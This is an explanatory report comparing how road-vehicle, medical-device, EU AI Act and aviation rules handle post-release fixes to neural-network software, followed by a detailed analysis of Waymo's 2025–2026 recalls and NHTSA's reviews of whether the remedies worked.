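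A UN regulation on automated driving will soon offer an approval that many countries recognise. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported in June that the UN's vehicle-standards forum had approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving. These rules are not yet in force as an approval regulation. The United Nations (2026) sent draft Regulation 185 to the participating countries on 30 July. It will count as adopted after six months, at the end of January 2027, unless more than a fifth of those countries object.

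The new regulation should change how authorities judge a repair. According to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the regulation relies more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on fixed tests with pass marks. A manufacturer that released the new cyclist weights would probably spend less effort repeating standard manoeuvres and more showing that its safety argument still held.

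In October 2026, Japan proposed that the UN group consider specific requirements for end-to-end systems. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan is concerned that it is hard to see how these systems make decisions, to reproduce their behaviour and to find root causes after an accident. Engineers face the same three problems when debugging them.

### Medical devices: approving a change in advance

In the US, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must authorise most medical devices of moderate or high risk before sale. The most common route, called 510(k), requires the manufacturer to show that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. After that, a change to the device needs a new 510(k) if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The manufacturer decides whether it could and records its reasons.

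Manufacturers can often fix ordinary bugs without a new 510(k). Under FDA guidance from 2017 on software changes, they usually don't need one if the only purpose of a change is to return a device to its authorised specification. This works well when a programmer has typed the wrong number, but it is much less clear what the specification of a neural network is. If the training examples serve as the specification, as the National Academies suggest, then adding examples also changes the specification.

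A *predetermined change control plan* avoids the problem. Congress gave the FDA explicit power to approve such plans in December 2022. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan have three parts:

- a description of the changes that the manufacturer intends to make;
- the method for developing, validating and releasing them;
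- an assessment of their likely effects.

The FDA reviews the plan together with the device, and the manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new submission for each one. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) note in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that the guidance covers all three main routes to market and explains when a change still needs a new submission.

Suppose a network that marks possible fractures on X-rays misses many of them on images from one make of scanner. The manufacturer's plan allows retraining on images from additional scanners. It requires each new version to find at least 95% of the fractures in a sealed set of test images, raise no more false alarms than the old version, and do no worse for any age group. If the retrained network passes, the manufacturer can release it at once. If it misses any target, the engineers have to try again or go back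 to the FDA.

The manufacturer has to predict only the kind of change that would repair a fault, not the fault itself. This suits retraining, because the same procedure can correct many different weaknesses. If the device were authorised only for adults, the manufacturer could not use the plan to extend its use to children.

One early example is Caption Guidance, which the FDA authorised in February 2020. The software guides medical staff without specialist training as they move an ultrasound probe to get usable pictures of the heart. In its 2021 action plan for AI software, the FDA singled out the device partly because the manufacturer had included a predetermined change control plan for future modifications. The authorisation shows that the FDA will accept such a plan, but not whether later versions of the software were better.

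A change outside the plan that needs a new 510(k) takes longer. The FDA aims to decide within 90 days, not counting time spent waiting for the company's answers. If a correction reduces a risk to health, the manufacturer must also report it within ten working days of starting it, even with a plan in place.

### Substantial modification under the EU AI Act

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act contains a similar idea. Before selling a high-risk AI system, a provider must have it checked against the Act's requirements in a conformity assessment. The system needs a new assessment after a *substantial modification*. Article 3(23) defines this as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose.

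Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn after release are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and documented them at the first assessment. A provider that expected to retrain the fracture network could describe the procedure at that assessment. If it did not, it would have to argue after retraining that the new weights left compliance unaffected.

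Most of the Act does not apply directly to vehicles and aircraft, which are listed in Section B of Annex I. Instead, the Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes future rules under the vehicle and aviation laws. The new cyclist weights would therefore not trigger a conformity assessment under the Act, however much they changed the car's behaviour.

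Medical devices were listed in Section A when the EU adopted the Act in 2024. The requirements apply directly to Section A products that an outside body has to assess. In December 2025 the Commission proposed moving medical devices to Section B, which would leave most of the detail to medical-device law.

The high-risk rules do not apply yet because the EU postponed them through a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus, which was in force by 29 July 2026, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those used in employment or education, and 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in regulated products.

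High-risk systems already on the market when the rules begin to apply will mostly stay outside them until their design changes significantly. A manufacturer with an old device might therefore put off a major repair, because the repair would make the device subject to the whole Act. A small correction to one network probably would not count as a significant design change, but a careful lawyer might still advise against making it.

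### Aircraft software

Aviation authorities control changes most tightly. The holder of an aircraft design's type certificate needs approval to change the design. If a change is minor, meaning it has no appreciable effect on airworthiness, an approved company can often handle it under procedures the authority has already accepted. Major changes need closer review.

For software, manufacturers normally follow DO-178C, a 2011 document from the US standards body RTCA. It is voluntary, because the authorities accept it as one way of showing compliance, but few companies would try another. It has up to 71 objectives, depending on how serious a failure would be. After a change, engineers revisit the safety assessment and trace which requirements, code, data and timing the change could affect. They then verify all the affected parts again, including unchanged code that depends on the changed code.

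DO-178C makes some planned changes easier by letting developers keep adjustable values in a separate file and verify the program in advance for every value the file may contain. If an aircraft had the tracking code from the late stop, its developers could change the number of detections from ten to three and verify only the new file. They would still have to show in the safety assessment that three was a sensible number.

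Engineers cannot do the same for the vision network. DO-178C relies on tracing code to written requirements, and they cannot trace to any requirement why one of several million weights is 0.12 rather than 0.13. They would need an assurance method that their authority had agreed to beforehand, and would have to apply it again to the new weights. DO-178C sets no time limit for any of this work.

### What the safety standards add

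Three standards describe what a careful developer of road vehicles should do after a change. No general law in the US or the EU requires manufacturers to follow them.

**ISO 26262** covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electronic systems. It requires engineers to write a change request and analyse how the change could affect safety and existing documents. An authorised person then accepts or rejects the request, and the team repeats any verification the analysis shows is needed. The standard suits the fault in the tracking code, but it suits the vision network less well because the computer runs the old weights exactly as the designers intended and still misses the cyclist.

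**ISO 21448** covers that second kind of hazard, in which a system works as designed but the design is not good enough for the conditions. During operation, the developer monitors the vehicles for hazards that earlier analysis missed. If the risk is unacceptable, the developer goes back to the design and validation steps. For missed cyclists, this means finding out which views and weather cause the misses and showing that the new weights work in those conditions.

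**UL 4600**, which covers the safety case for autonomous products, requires the developer to keep the safety case consistent with the system, analyse the effects of each change, and track measurements that would reveal a false assumption. For example, if the safety case assumed that the network missed no more than one cyclist in 10,000, the developer would have to monitor the miss rate on the road. An independent assessor also has to consider whether a change calls for a new assessment.

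Voluntary standards can become hard to avoid. The European Commission requires anyone who assesses an automated vehicle under its 2022 rules to be competent in ISO 26262 and an earlier version of ISO 21448. VCA names ISO 24089, on software updates, as the closest standard to UN Regulation 156. A manufacturer can use other methods, but must then persuade an assessor who knows these standards.

The three road-vehicle standards require an impact analysis, and its result determines how many old tests the engineers have to repeat. For a retrained network, much of the work comes from the difficulty of knowing what has changed, and it would remain even without regulation.

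### The same correction compared

In the two medical rows, the correction is the retrained fracture network, and for aircraft it is a similar network that detects obstacles on a runway.

| Rules | What brings in an outside body | What the manufacturer must test or document | Who decides on release | Waiting time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US road vehicles | A safety defect in the old version | A defect report, but no prescribed tests of the fix | Manufacturer | None |
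| UN and EU type approval | An effect on approved characteristics or on the validity of test results | An impact assessment for every update, and sometimes a new test report | Manufacturer, or the authority if the approval is affected | None, or as long as the authority takes |
| US medical devices | A significant change outside an approved plan | The tests in the plan, or a new submission | Manufacturer within the plan, FDA outside it | None within the plan, otherwise a 90-day target |
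| EU AI Act, medical devices from August 2028 | A substantial modification | A new conformity assessment | Manufacturer first, then the assessment body | No fixed limit |
| Aircraft | A change to the approved design | Impact analysis and verification of everything affected | Aviation authority, or a company acting under its approval | No fixed limit |

The table only partly supports the claim that regulation makes repeated fixing expensive. The claim fits aircraft well. It also fits type approval when a change has to go to the approval authority, which seems more likely for retraining than for a confined code change. It does not fit US road vehicles, because the manufacturer can release a fix before resolving any dispute with NHTSA. Federal approval therefore can't explain the lack of research on repairing American robotaxis after release.

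### Slow approval and poor fixes

People who want lighter rules argue that delaying a fix leaves a known danger on the road. Suppose a fleet drives four million miles a week, and its failure to detect cyclists causes one serious crash every ten million miles. During a 13-week review, the fleet drives 52 million miles with the old network and has about five such crashes.

Suppose also that one fix in 20 contains a regression that causes a serious crash every million miles and takes two weeks to discover and withdraw. Without review, each bad fix causes about eight crashes, an average of 0.4 per fix released. Even a reviewer who caught every bad fix would prevent fewer crashes than the delay caused.

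If the company instead keeps its cars off wet roads during the review, the old network misses no cyclists in the rain. The review then prevents 0.4 crashes, though the company loses some business. The case for approval before release is therefore strongest when the operator can withdraw the dangerous function during the review. A robotaxi company can do this in minutes, but it is harder for a carmaker whose customers have to get to work in the rain, or for a hospital with only one scanner.

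Smith describes the same choice from the manufacturer's side. Because over-the-air updates are quick, a company may have only seconds to decide whether to disable a faulty feature, restrict it or leave it running until a fix is ready. It then has to decide how much to test the fix, and American law leaves that almost entirely to the company, which is under pressure to end the problem quickly.

Smith also points to the Boeing 737 MAX as evidence that software fixes for hardware problems can create new problems. Boeing added software to compensate for the effect of larger engines on the aircraft's handling. A single faulty sensor could cause the software to push the nose down, and two crashes killed 346 people. Supporters of strict approval can argue that outsiders should have examined the software more closely. Critics can reply that the aircraft had been through one of the world's most demanding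 approval systems, in which the US authority had delegated much of the work to Boeing. After the second crash, the aircraft stayed grounded in the US for 20 months while Boeing corrected the software and the authority reviewed the changes. The delay was very expensive, but no passengers flew with the old software in that time.

An outside review may also miss the regressions that matter. An assessor who watches a few dozen manoeuvres on a track is very unlikely to see a failure that occurs once in a million miles. The review probably does more good by forcing the manufacturer to analyse the change and keep records before anyone asks for them. But if each review takes a lot of effort, manufacturers have a reason to submit fixes in batches. A known fault then stays in the cars for longer, and if the combined update causes a new failure, the engineers have more changes to search through.

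For retrained networks, the FDA's approach looks better than either extreme. The regulator examines the test and the pass mark once, and the manufacturer can then correct the network as often as necessary. Vehicle rules have no close equivalent. Regulation 156 requires a certified update procedure but sets no pass mark for the driving. Setting one would be harder than for X-rays. A sealed set of images can be used to test whether a network finds fractures, but a network that finds more cyclists may also make the car brake for road spray, and only driving tests would reveal that.

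## Releasing a fix to a fleet and checking that it worked

Once a robotaxi company decides a fix is ready, it has to install the new software in every car and check whether the failure has stopped. Installation takes days, but checking can take far longer. In November 2025 Waymo finished updating its fleet so that its cars would stay stopped for school buses. A year later NHTSA began investigating whether the update had worked.

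### Over-the-air delivery and staged release

The company signs each over-the-air update with a cryptographic key so that cars can reject files from anyone else. A car can download the update while driving, but it installs it when parked because the driving computer has to restart. Many designs have two storage areas. The car runs the old version from one and writes the new version to the other. If the new version fails its start-up checks, the car restarts with the old one. If an update fails, UN Regulation 156 requires the vehicle to restore the previous version or go into a safe state.

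Each car then reports which version it has. The company needs that record because the fleet runs two versions during the release, and an incident is evidence against the fix only if the car involved had received it.

Companies usually release an update in stages, starting with a small group of cars. In October 2025 NHTSA estimated that about 2,000 Waymo vehicles were driving two million miles a week, or roughly 1,000 miles each. Suppose a fleet of 3,000 such cars receives an update that causes one serious crash every million miles:

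| Cars with the update | Miles in a week | Chance of at least one such crash in that week |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30,000 | 3% |
| 300 | 300,000 | 26% |
| 3,000 | 3 million | 95% |

The small groups limit the harm but will probably not reveal the fault, so companies also track more frequent events, such as hard braking or requests for remote help. If the old software brakes hard once every 2,000 miles, 30 cars should do so about 15 times a week. The company might decide in advance to stop the release if the count reaches 24 in a week. Under that rule, it would stop a harmless update about 2% of the time and an update that doubled the rate of hard braking nearly 90% of the time. The rule would do little to catch a fault that makes cars brake too rarely.

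After stopping a release, the company can return the updated cars to the previous software version (a *rollback*). A rollback brings back every fault the update fixed. It may be impossible if the older software cannot read the current maps or communicate with the company's current servers.

The company can also restrict where or when the cars drive. It can take them off freeways or keep them parked in heavy rain, often by changing maps and dispatch instructions instead of the driving software. Such a limit can take effect within hours, before anyone has found the fault.

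### How Waymo's cars came to pass school buses

US drivers generally must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights and has extended its stop arm, a folding stop sign on its side. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped or slowed for a bus and then drove past it too soon. Waymo gives its account of the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the form companies use to report safety defects.

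The cars had features meant to keep them from blocking priority vehicles, which include public buses and school buses. If the software classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking that bus or another priority vehicle, the car could drive on to clear the way.

These features had not caused this kind of failure before the software release of 20 August 2025, which changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, the software began to determine that cars were in the way. The failure was therefore a regression, and it resembles the feature interactions that ARIEL repairs, because staying out of a bus's way and waiting for it are both sensible. Engineers who tested the new predictions only for accuracy might have found nothing wrong.

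| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Mid-September 2025 | The August release reaches most of the fleet |
| 22 September | Waymo's monitoring picks up the first known event, in which a car slows to 5 miles per hour for a bus and then passes it |
| October | Engineers investigate a rise in such events, identify the behaviour and write a fix |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation after a media report |
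| 30 October | Waymo's Field Safety Committee decides to release the fix outside the normal schedule |
| 5–17 November | Waymo updates the fleet in stages |
| 2 December | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall |
| 10 December | Waymo files recall 25E084 for 3,067 vehicles |

The media report concerned a car in Atlanta that drove around the front of a bus near children who were getting off. This incident also happened on 22 September, but the Atlanta car stopped before driving around the bus, so it may not be the car in Waymo's account.

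Waymo approved the fix 38 days after the first known event and had updated every car by day 56. Waymo wrote that the behaviour appeared only with the August release, so returning to the earlier software might have stopped the failure sooner. Waymo gave no reason in the filing for choosing a new fix instead, but it may have judged the older version worse in other ways.

The fix stops a car from prioritising clearing the way over waiting for the bus. Waymo included other improvements to behaviour around school buses in the same release, so even a clear fall in incidents could not be credited to any one change. Waymo knew of 12 citations, dated between 25 September and 14 November, and no collisions. It owned every affected car, so it had no customers to notify. The whole fleet had already had the fix for 23 days when Waymo filed the recall.

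Waymo filed its recall under pressure. On 24 November Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, emailed the company about 19 incidents that the Austin school district had documented. In the email, *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (2025), Topka asked whether Waymo had stopped driving at pick-up and drop-off times, as the district wanted, and whether it would file a recall for any fix. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), Waymo agreed to the recall but would not suspend service because it considered its recent fixes sufficient.

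### Incidents after the update

The Robot Report describes a letter in which the Austin district said that five of its 19 incidents came after Waymo had assured it that software updates would solve the problem. NHTSA knew of the letter a week after the staged release ended, so some of the cars in those five incidents may still have had the old software, which makes the incidents difficult to interpret. The district had counted 20 incidents by early January, according to Campus Safety's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses* (2026).

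In *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates serious transport accidents, reconstructed an incident that happened on 12 January 2026, well after the update. An empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus picking up students in Austin. It then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody crashed.

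This does not look like the fault that Waymo had repaired. The car waited and requested help, then moved after a person gave it a wrong answer. Even if the software repair worked, this car would still have passed the bus. The software may also have a second weakness, since a car that confidently recognised the flashing lights would not have needed to request help. The NTSB findings are preliminary, and the agency has not yet determined a probable cause for this incident or the others in Austin, including one two days later involving a bus on a special-needs route.

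NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006 on 6 November 2026, according to The Machine Record, a public register of incidents involving commercial robots. The query covers 2,895 vehicles. NHTSA said most of the incidents it had identified came after Waymo reported the update complete (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). The agency will assess whether the remedy was adequate and look for the causes of the later incidents. A recall query is an investigation, and opening one does not mean NHTSA has found that the remedy failed.

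When Waymo announced the recall, it said the update completed by 17 November had meaningfully improved performance (Shepardson, *Waymo to Issue Recall Over Self-Driving Vehicles Driving Past Stopped School Buses*, 2025). Two weeks after the query opened, Waymo said its technology outperforms comparable human drivers and greatly reduces crashes that cause injuries (Claims Journal, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*, 2026). Neither statement gives the rate at which updated cars pass stopped buses.

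### Why a count of incidents cannot settle it

The faulty software was in wide use for about two months before the update was complete, and NHTSA opened its query almost a year after that. The longer period after the update gave more time for incidents, even if each car had become much safer.

Suppose a fleet drives for 40 school days before a fix and 160 after it. It covers 400,000 miles per school day before the fix and 800,000 after it, because the company has added cars. People notice 15 illegal passes before the fix and 36 after it. They catch half of all illegal passes in the first period and 90% in the second, because by then more buses have cameras and the company searches its recordings more carefully.

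| Measure | Before the fix | After the fix | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes noticed | 15 | 36 | +140% |
| Noticed per school day | 0.375 | 0.225 | −40% |
| Noticed per million miles | 0.94 | 0.28 | −70% |
| Estimated true passes per million miles | 1.88 | 0.31 | −83% |

The true incident rate per mile fell to a sixth of its earlier value after the fix, even though more than two thirds of the incidents happened in that period.

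Counting failures per mile can mislead too, because a car on a freeway at midnight will not meet a school bus. Suppose the fleet met 100 stopped buses per million miles before the fix but only 25 afterwards, because the company had expanded its freeway and night service. It would then have passed 30 of 1,600 stopped buses (1.9%) before the fix and 40 of 3,200 (1.3%) after it. That is an improvement of only a third, and if the fix had done nothing, a difference at least that large would still arise by chance about one time in ten. If the fleet had met 15 buses per million miles after the fix instead of 25, the updated cars would have been slightly more likely to pass a bus than the old ones.

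The best denominator is therefore the number of stopped school buses the cars encountered. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo for that number for every vehicle. It also asked which exact software version was running in each incident, how Waymo had learned of the incident, and when the car had requested remote help. With those answers, NHTSA could calculate a rate for each version and separate the repaired fault from mistakes by remote assistants. It would still have to check that Waymo had searched equally hard for passes in both periods, for example by having people review a random sample of bus encounters from each.

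During the staged release, between 5 and 17 November 2025, some Waymo cars had the fix while others did not, on the same school days and probably in the same cities. Comparing the two groups would remove most differences in season, traffic and detection, but the release covered only nine weekdays. At the rates in the example, with half the miles on each version, the old software would produce about three passes and the new software probably none or one. A result of three to none would occur one time in eight even if the fix had no effect. A company could get a clearer answer by updating more slowly, but that would leave cars with a known fault near children for longer.

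A fix can remove the fault that engineers found without fully solving the problem. If Waymo's update eliminated the decision to clear the way but remote assistants kept giving wrong answers, the school district would still see cars passing its buses. A complete check should also look for the opposite failure, in which a car that is now less likely to move blocks a bus or an ambulance.

### Flooded roads and closed freeway lanes

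In three of its 2026 recalls, Waymo limited where its cars could drive before it had a software remedy. The first followed an event on 20 April, when an empty car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and carried on. The fault was apparently in how the car responded to the water, since it had detected it.

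Waymo restricted the fleet the same day. It used weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from faster roads when and where the risk of flooding was high, and four days later it decided on a recall. Waymo was still developing the final remedy when it filed its report. In a letter of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA told the company to amend the report because it did not describe a final remedy.

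A limit like this protects people only where the company can predict the danger. A burst water main can flood a road on a dry day, and the car would then rely on the same software as before.

Waymo has had more trouble with freeway construction zones. The original version of NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), dated 17 June, describes the first events. One car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' awareness of closures. On 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area entered closed lanes by driving between the cones. Waymo said the cars had given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. It restricted freeway driving again the next day.

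Waymo amended the filing on 2 July, after the remedy was ready. It told NHTSA that the new software recognised construction zones better, gave them more priority over other hazards, and slowed the car when it might be in one. The company had also changed how it identified planned closures and allowed remote assistants to do more. It began updating cars on 16 June, started returning to freeways on 25 June and finished the updates by 29 June.

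Waymo's cars entered closed lanes again that autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. California banned the cars from freeways on 11 November. The state judged them a hazard despite earlier corrective actions, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) notes that this was the second halt to Waymo's freeway rides in the state that year.

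The June software may still have helped. Waymo's filings list 13 events in April and May, and the later recall lists 11 in October and November, but comparing the two periods would require knowing how many closures the cars passed in each. The events are also not independent. Seven happened on one day in May, and three cars entered the same closure in November. Cars with identical software tend to make the same mistake at the same place, so 11 incidents may amount to far fewer separate tests of the fix. The regulator did not need an exact rate to act, however, because people work in those lanes and the remedy had not kept the cars out.

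Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November 2026. One, numbered 26E086, covers events involving closed freeway lanes. Claims Journal reported that Waymo knew of no collisions or injuries from those events and was still working on a remedy. The cars are staying off freeways for now.

The other recall concerns intersections where police officers or other emergency workers direct traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a Waymo had obeyed an officer's directions before something briefly blocked its view of the officer. Waymo finished that update on 6 November, 13 days before filing. The failure partly resembles the late stop, in which a van hid the cyclist, but it is unclear from Waymo's public description whether its software also lost track of a person it had already seen.

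### How many vehicles each recall covers

News reports differ on the size of the November recalls. Rivers says each covered 4,488 vehicles with Waymo's fifth- and sixth-generation systems. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* mentions a report that gives 3,871. Both versions of the June freeway filing also give 3,871, as does NHTSA's letter confirming that filing, *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026). The report probably repeated the June figure, so 4,488 is the better number for November.

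| Recall | Subject | Vehicles | State of the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25E084, December 2025 | Stopped school buses | 3,067 | Software installed before filing; under review since November 2026 |
| 26E026, May 2026 | Flooded roads | 3,791 | Operating limits; software in development when filed |
| 26E035, June 2026 | Freeway construction zones | 3,871 | Operating limits, then software in June |
| 26E086, November 2026 | Closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | Operating limits; software in development |
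| Second recall, November 2026 | Traffic directed by hand | 4,488 | Software installed before filing |

The totals differ mainly because Waymo's fleet was growing. The June recall covered only fifth-generation systems capable of driverless freeway driving, yet it included more vehicles than the May recall, which covered both generations. The recall query on school buses covers 172 fewer vehicles than the recall itself, perhaps because some cars had left service.

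### Tesla's Autopilot remedy

NHTSA had already questioned an over-the-air remedy on a much larger fleet. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars because the controls in Autopilot might not do enough to keep drivers attentive. Autopilot is a driver-assistance system, not an ADS, because the driver has to supervise it at all times. The update made warnings more prominent and added checks of driver attention.

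In April 2024 NHTSA opened recall query RQ24009 into whether the remedy was adequate. It cited results from its own preliminary tests, as well as crashes in cars that had received the update, and it soon counted 20 such crashes. It also noted that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and that drivers could easily reverse that part. The query was still open in 2025, with no finding.

A count of 20 crashes has the same weakness as a count of passed buses, because the number expected without the update depends on how far people drove with Autopilot on. Tesla's remedy is also harder to judge than Waymo's because it works only if drivers respond to the warnings, which they may learn to ignore. Waymo can install one version in every car and expect them all to follow the same rules. A test before release can show that a warning appears on time, but not how drivers will respond to it after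 six months.

### What Waymo has disclosed about its debugging

The school-bus case is good evidence that a company can trace a real field fault to its cause. Waymo's engineers noticed that passes had become more frequent, linked the rise to a change in prediction, and explained why that change affected cars waiting for buses. It is unknown whether they used techniques from published research. The filing mentions "successful validation" of the fix but doesn't specify whether Waymo replayed recordings, rebuilt the incidents in a simulator or drove on a track. Waymo left the form's space for the cause blank in all three recalls with available filings (25E084, 26E026 and 26E035), although it explained the school-bus fault elsewhere on the form.

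Waymo probably records enough to use some of those techniques. In its December 2025 request, NHTSA asked for video of each incident, with the car's planned path and the paths it had predicted for other road users. ACAV compares the same kinds of data to determine whether prediction or planning was at fault. If Waymo could supply that data, its engineers could have made the same comparison for every incident in which a car passed a bus.

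They could also have rerun the recordings with the software from before August. Even without traffic that reacted to the car, this would have shown whether the older version also decided to clear the way at the moment the car began to move. The filing does not mention such a test.

With the freeway recalls, the doubt is instead whether Waymo found every fault. Waymo named two faults in June and changed the software to address both. Cars entered closed lanes again in October, so either the changes were too weak or the cars had a third fault. Waymo has not said publicly which. It also has not explained in its filings why tests of the August 2025 release missed the school-bus regression, how many closures or stopped buses the cars have handled correctly, or what results would make it halt a staged release. NHTSA asked for many of these details about school buses, including the results of any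 simulations and every relevant software change since March 2020.
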